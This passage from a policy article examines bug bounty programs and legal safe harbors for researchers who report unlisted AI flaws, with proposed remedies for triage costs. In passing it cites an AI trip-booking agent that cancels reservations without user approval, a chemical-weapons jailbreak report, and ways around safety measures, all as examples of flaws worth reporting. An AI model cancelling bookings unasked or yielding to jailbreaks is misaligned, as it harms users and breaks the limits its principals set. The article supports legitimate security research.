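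Google went furthest when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program on October 1. It said the "vast majority" of automated submissions weren't valid. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google will still consider some of these flaws through its cloud program and has promised an update in early 2027.

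None of these restrictions was specific to AI products. Google's suspension affects open-source projects such as Go and Angular, but not its AI bounty. GitHub and Apple changed the rules for their entire programs. The CVE forum covered all kinds of software, though a few participants mentioned prompt attacks and data leaks. The events of 2026 therefore show how burdensome triage has become, but not that open lists of AI flaws have failed.

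They also don't show that companies under pressure close their category lists. Apple limited the number of reports, but it still considers any issue that affects users' security for a reward, even if it matches none of the published categories. The industry is also still paying researchers, and Google expected its total rewards to rise in 2026 from the previous year's record of $17.1 million.

### What researchers risk

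A researcher who spends weeks on an unlisted flaw may earn nothing and have little recourse. Microsoft's terms, updated on November 20, 2026, give it sole discretion over rewards. A researcher can ask for one review of a decision within 30 days, and the result is final. Anyone with a legal claim over the program can recover at most $100 in direct damages. Apple's *Terms and Conditions* also reserve "exclusive discretion" over rewards and give researchers three weeks to request a reassessment.

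An unlisted flaw can fail to qualify for Microsoft's standard award even though the company considers impact. The award covers elevation of privilege, information disclosure, remote code execution and spoofing, which leaves out a flaw that only crashes a service. Microsoft says elsewhere in the same guidelines that any vulnerability with a significant impact may qualify for a bounty, but this doesn't guarantee that the researcher will be paid.

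Legal risk is more serious than losing a reward. Researchers need to know whether a safe harbor still protects them when they test for a type of flaw that the policy doesn't name. The answer depends on how the company defines protected research:

| Safe harbor | What it protects | Main limit for an unlisted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Research consistent with its bounty policy, and accidental or good-faith violations | Microsoft alone decides whether a violation was in good faith |
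| IBM | Good-faith testing for security flaws | The research must concern security |
| HackerOne, standard version | Good-faith testing for security flaws | The research must concern security |
| HackerOne, AI version | Good-faith research on AI, including unintended outputs and ways around safety measures | Covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls |
| Apple | In-scope, good-faith actions that would otherwise breach its software license | Waives only certain license terms |

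None of the five policies protects researchers only when they study listed attack types. IBM (2025), for instance, defines good faith by the researcher's purpose and efforts to avoid harm. If a researcher uses permitted methods on a permitted product, the novelty of the flaw shouldn't affect whether they are protected.

Microsoft's policy leaves more room for doubt. It asks researchers to contact the company before doing anything "inconsistent with or unaddressed by this policy", and counts asking significantly in their favor. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, uses nearly the same safe-harbor text. A researcher looking for a new type of attack is quite likely to do something the policy doesn't address, so the safest course is to describe the planned test and wait for a reply. This takes time and requires the researcher to reveal the idea before knowing whether it works.

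HackerOne argues on its *Safe Harbor* page that a company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection later because of a disagreement. It also wants protection to apply by default, rather than depend on terms that a researcher accepts only when submitting a report.

HackerOne's standard text still has a gap for AI. It protects people who test for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and the trip-booking agent's cancellations may not count as either. If a researcher shows the agent badly formatted pages to see what it cancels, the company could argue that this tests product quality. HackerOne (2026) introduced the AI version in January to remove such doubts. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim.

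Those exceptions matter because a company can punish a researcher without going to court. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from February 2025, describes companies that blocked safety research through restrictive terms or suspended researchers who reported flaws. None of the seven major AI developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection.

HackerOne turns on the standard safe harbor for all new programs, but a company has to select the AI version, so researchers should check the program's page for both. Neither covers other companies' systems. A researcher could let the trip-booking agent cancel reservations in a test account, but canceling real reservations would also involve the systems of the hotel, which hasn't offered safe harbor.

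A company can't bind prosecutors either. The US Justice Department has a policy on good-faith security research, and CyberScoop reports that HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on how that policy applies to AI.

Some companies let researchers ask for permission to test. OpenAI says its disclosure policy explains how to request authorization. This could help researchers whose attack type isn't listed, if the company answers before the product changes.

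### Ways to reduce the cost

Proof-of-concept requirements move some of the work from staff to researchers. Apple asks for at least a short, numbered list of steps that reproduce the issue, and refuses AI-generated findings that nobody has validated. For some attacks, it also uses "Target Flags", which researchers capture to prove that they got past a particular protection. A captured flag makes a report very easy to verify, but Apple has to place each flag in advance and doesn't offer them for every category, so flags are least likely to exist for a flaw that nobody expected.

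For an unlisted AI flaw, a company could instead ask for the exact inputs, the model version, the number of attempts and all the results, including failures. That would suit flaws that appear only some of the time. AI tools can fabricate such a record too, and participants at the CVE forum said they already spend time checking AI-generated proofs. Companies could avoid this problem by giving researchers a test environment that logs every attempt, as the DEF CON trial's organizers did.

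AI can help with the initial review of reports, within limits. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, told the forum about a tool that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist. This check doesn't depend on the type of flaw. Sorting reports into categories is riskier. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found language models better at recognizing vulnerable code than at choosing the specific weakness. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can misclassify reports without any sign of failure, and that people can manipulate them. A company with an open list would do better to automate checking whether a flaw exists than classifying it.

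Caps on open reports are simple, but they particularly discourage reports of unlisted flaws. Suppose a researcher can have five reports open and thinks a listed flaw has a 50% chance of earning $5,000, while an unlisted one has a 10% chance of earning the same amount. The expected rewards are $2,500 and $500. The researcher might submit both kinds if there were no cap, but with only five places it makes sense to save them all for listed flaws, so the company loses the unlisted reports first.

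Penalties for repeated bad reports are better targeted. Microsoft sets no limit on qualified submissions, but may suspend people who send many that no human has validated. After repeated ineligible reports, Apple may stop processing a person's submissions for 180 days, except those with especially strong proof. Such rules could still discourage people from reporting unlisted findings if staff count every refusal against them. A company that invites unlisted findings should exempt accurate, reproducible ones from these penalties, even if it decides they aren't security flaws.

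Publishing decisions on unlisted reports would make an open list more predictable. A company might announce that it accepted a report about an agent that canceled bookings without approval, because the user lost something of value. The next researcher could rely on that decision, and the company would have the start of a new category. Staff would have to write the summaries and delay some of them until a fix was ready. They could also find it awkward to refuse a similar report later, which is why the practice would help researchers.

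GitHub already does something like this for refusals. According to the summary on daily.dev, GitHub explained in May which situations it considers the user's responsibility, such as cloning a malicious repository. Cursor gave Mindgard's researchers a similar reason only after they had found the git.exe flaw.

A separate unpaid channel lets a company receive reports without promising money. Microsoft excludes harmful AI content from its bounties but accepts reports of it through the same portal, under the label "AI derived harm". Removing the reward should deter people who send automated reports for money, though not those who want public credit. The company still has to pay staff to read the reports, and may be tempted to cut that spending because nobody is waiting for a payment. Such a channel can be of little use, as when Barton-Cooper reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak and received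 an automated reply.

Companies don't agree on whether to keep the channels apart. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists several ways to report security flaws and other safety issues. On HackerOne, however, Anthropic closed its separate disclosure program to new reports and sent researchers to its bug bounty. A single channel means people don't have to guess where to report an unfamiliar flaw, but it works only if staff don't discard a report just because it can't earn a reward.

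The cheapest of these remedies is to give legal protection to more kinds of research than the company pays for. This may encourage more testing, and so more reports, but it doesn't oblige a company to pay for any of them. HackerOne says that adopting either of its safe harbors doesn't change a program's scope. A company could therefore pay only for listed flaws and still protect good-faith research into any other kind. It would have to say which products people may test and which methods are too dangerous, but it wouldn't have to predict what they will find.
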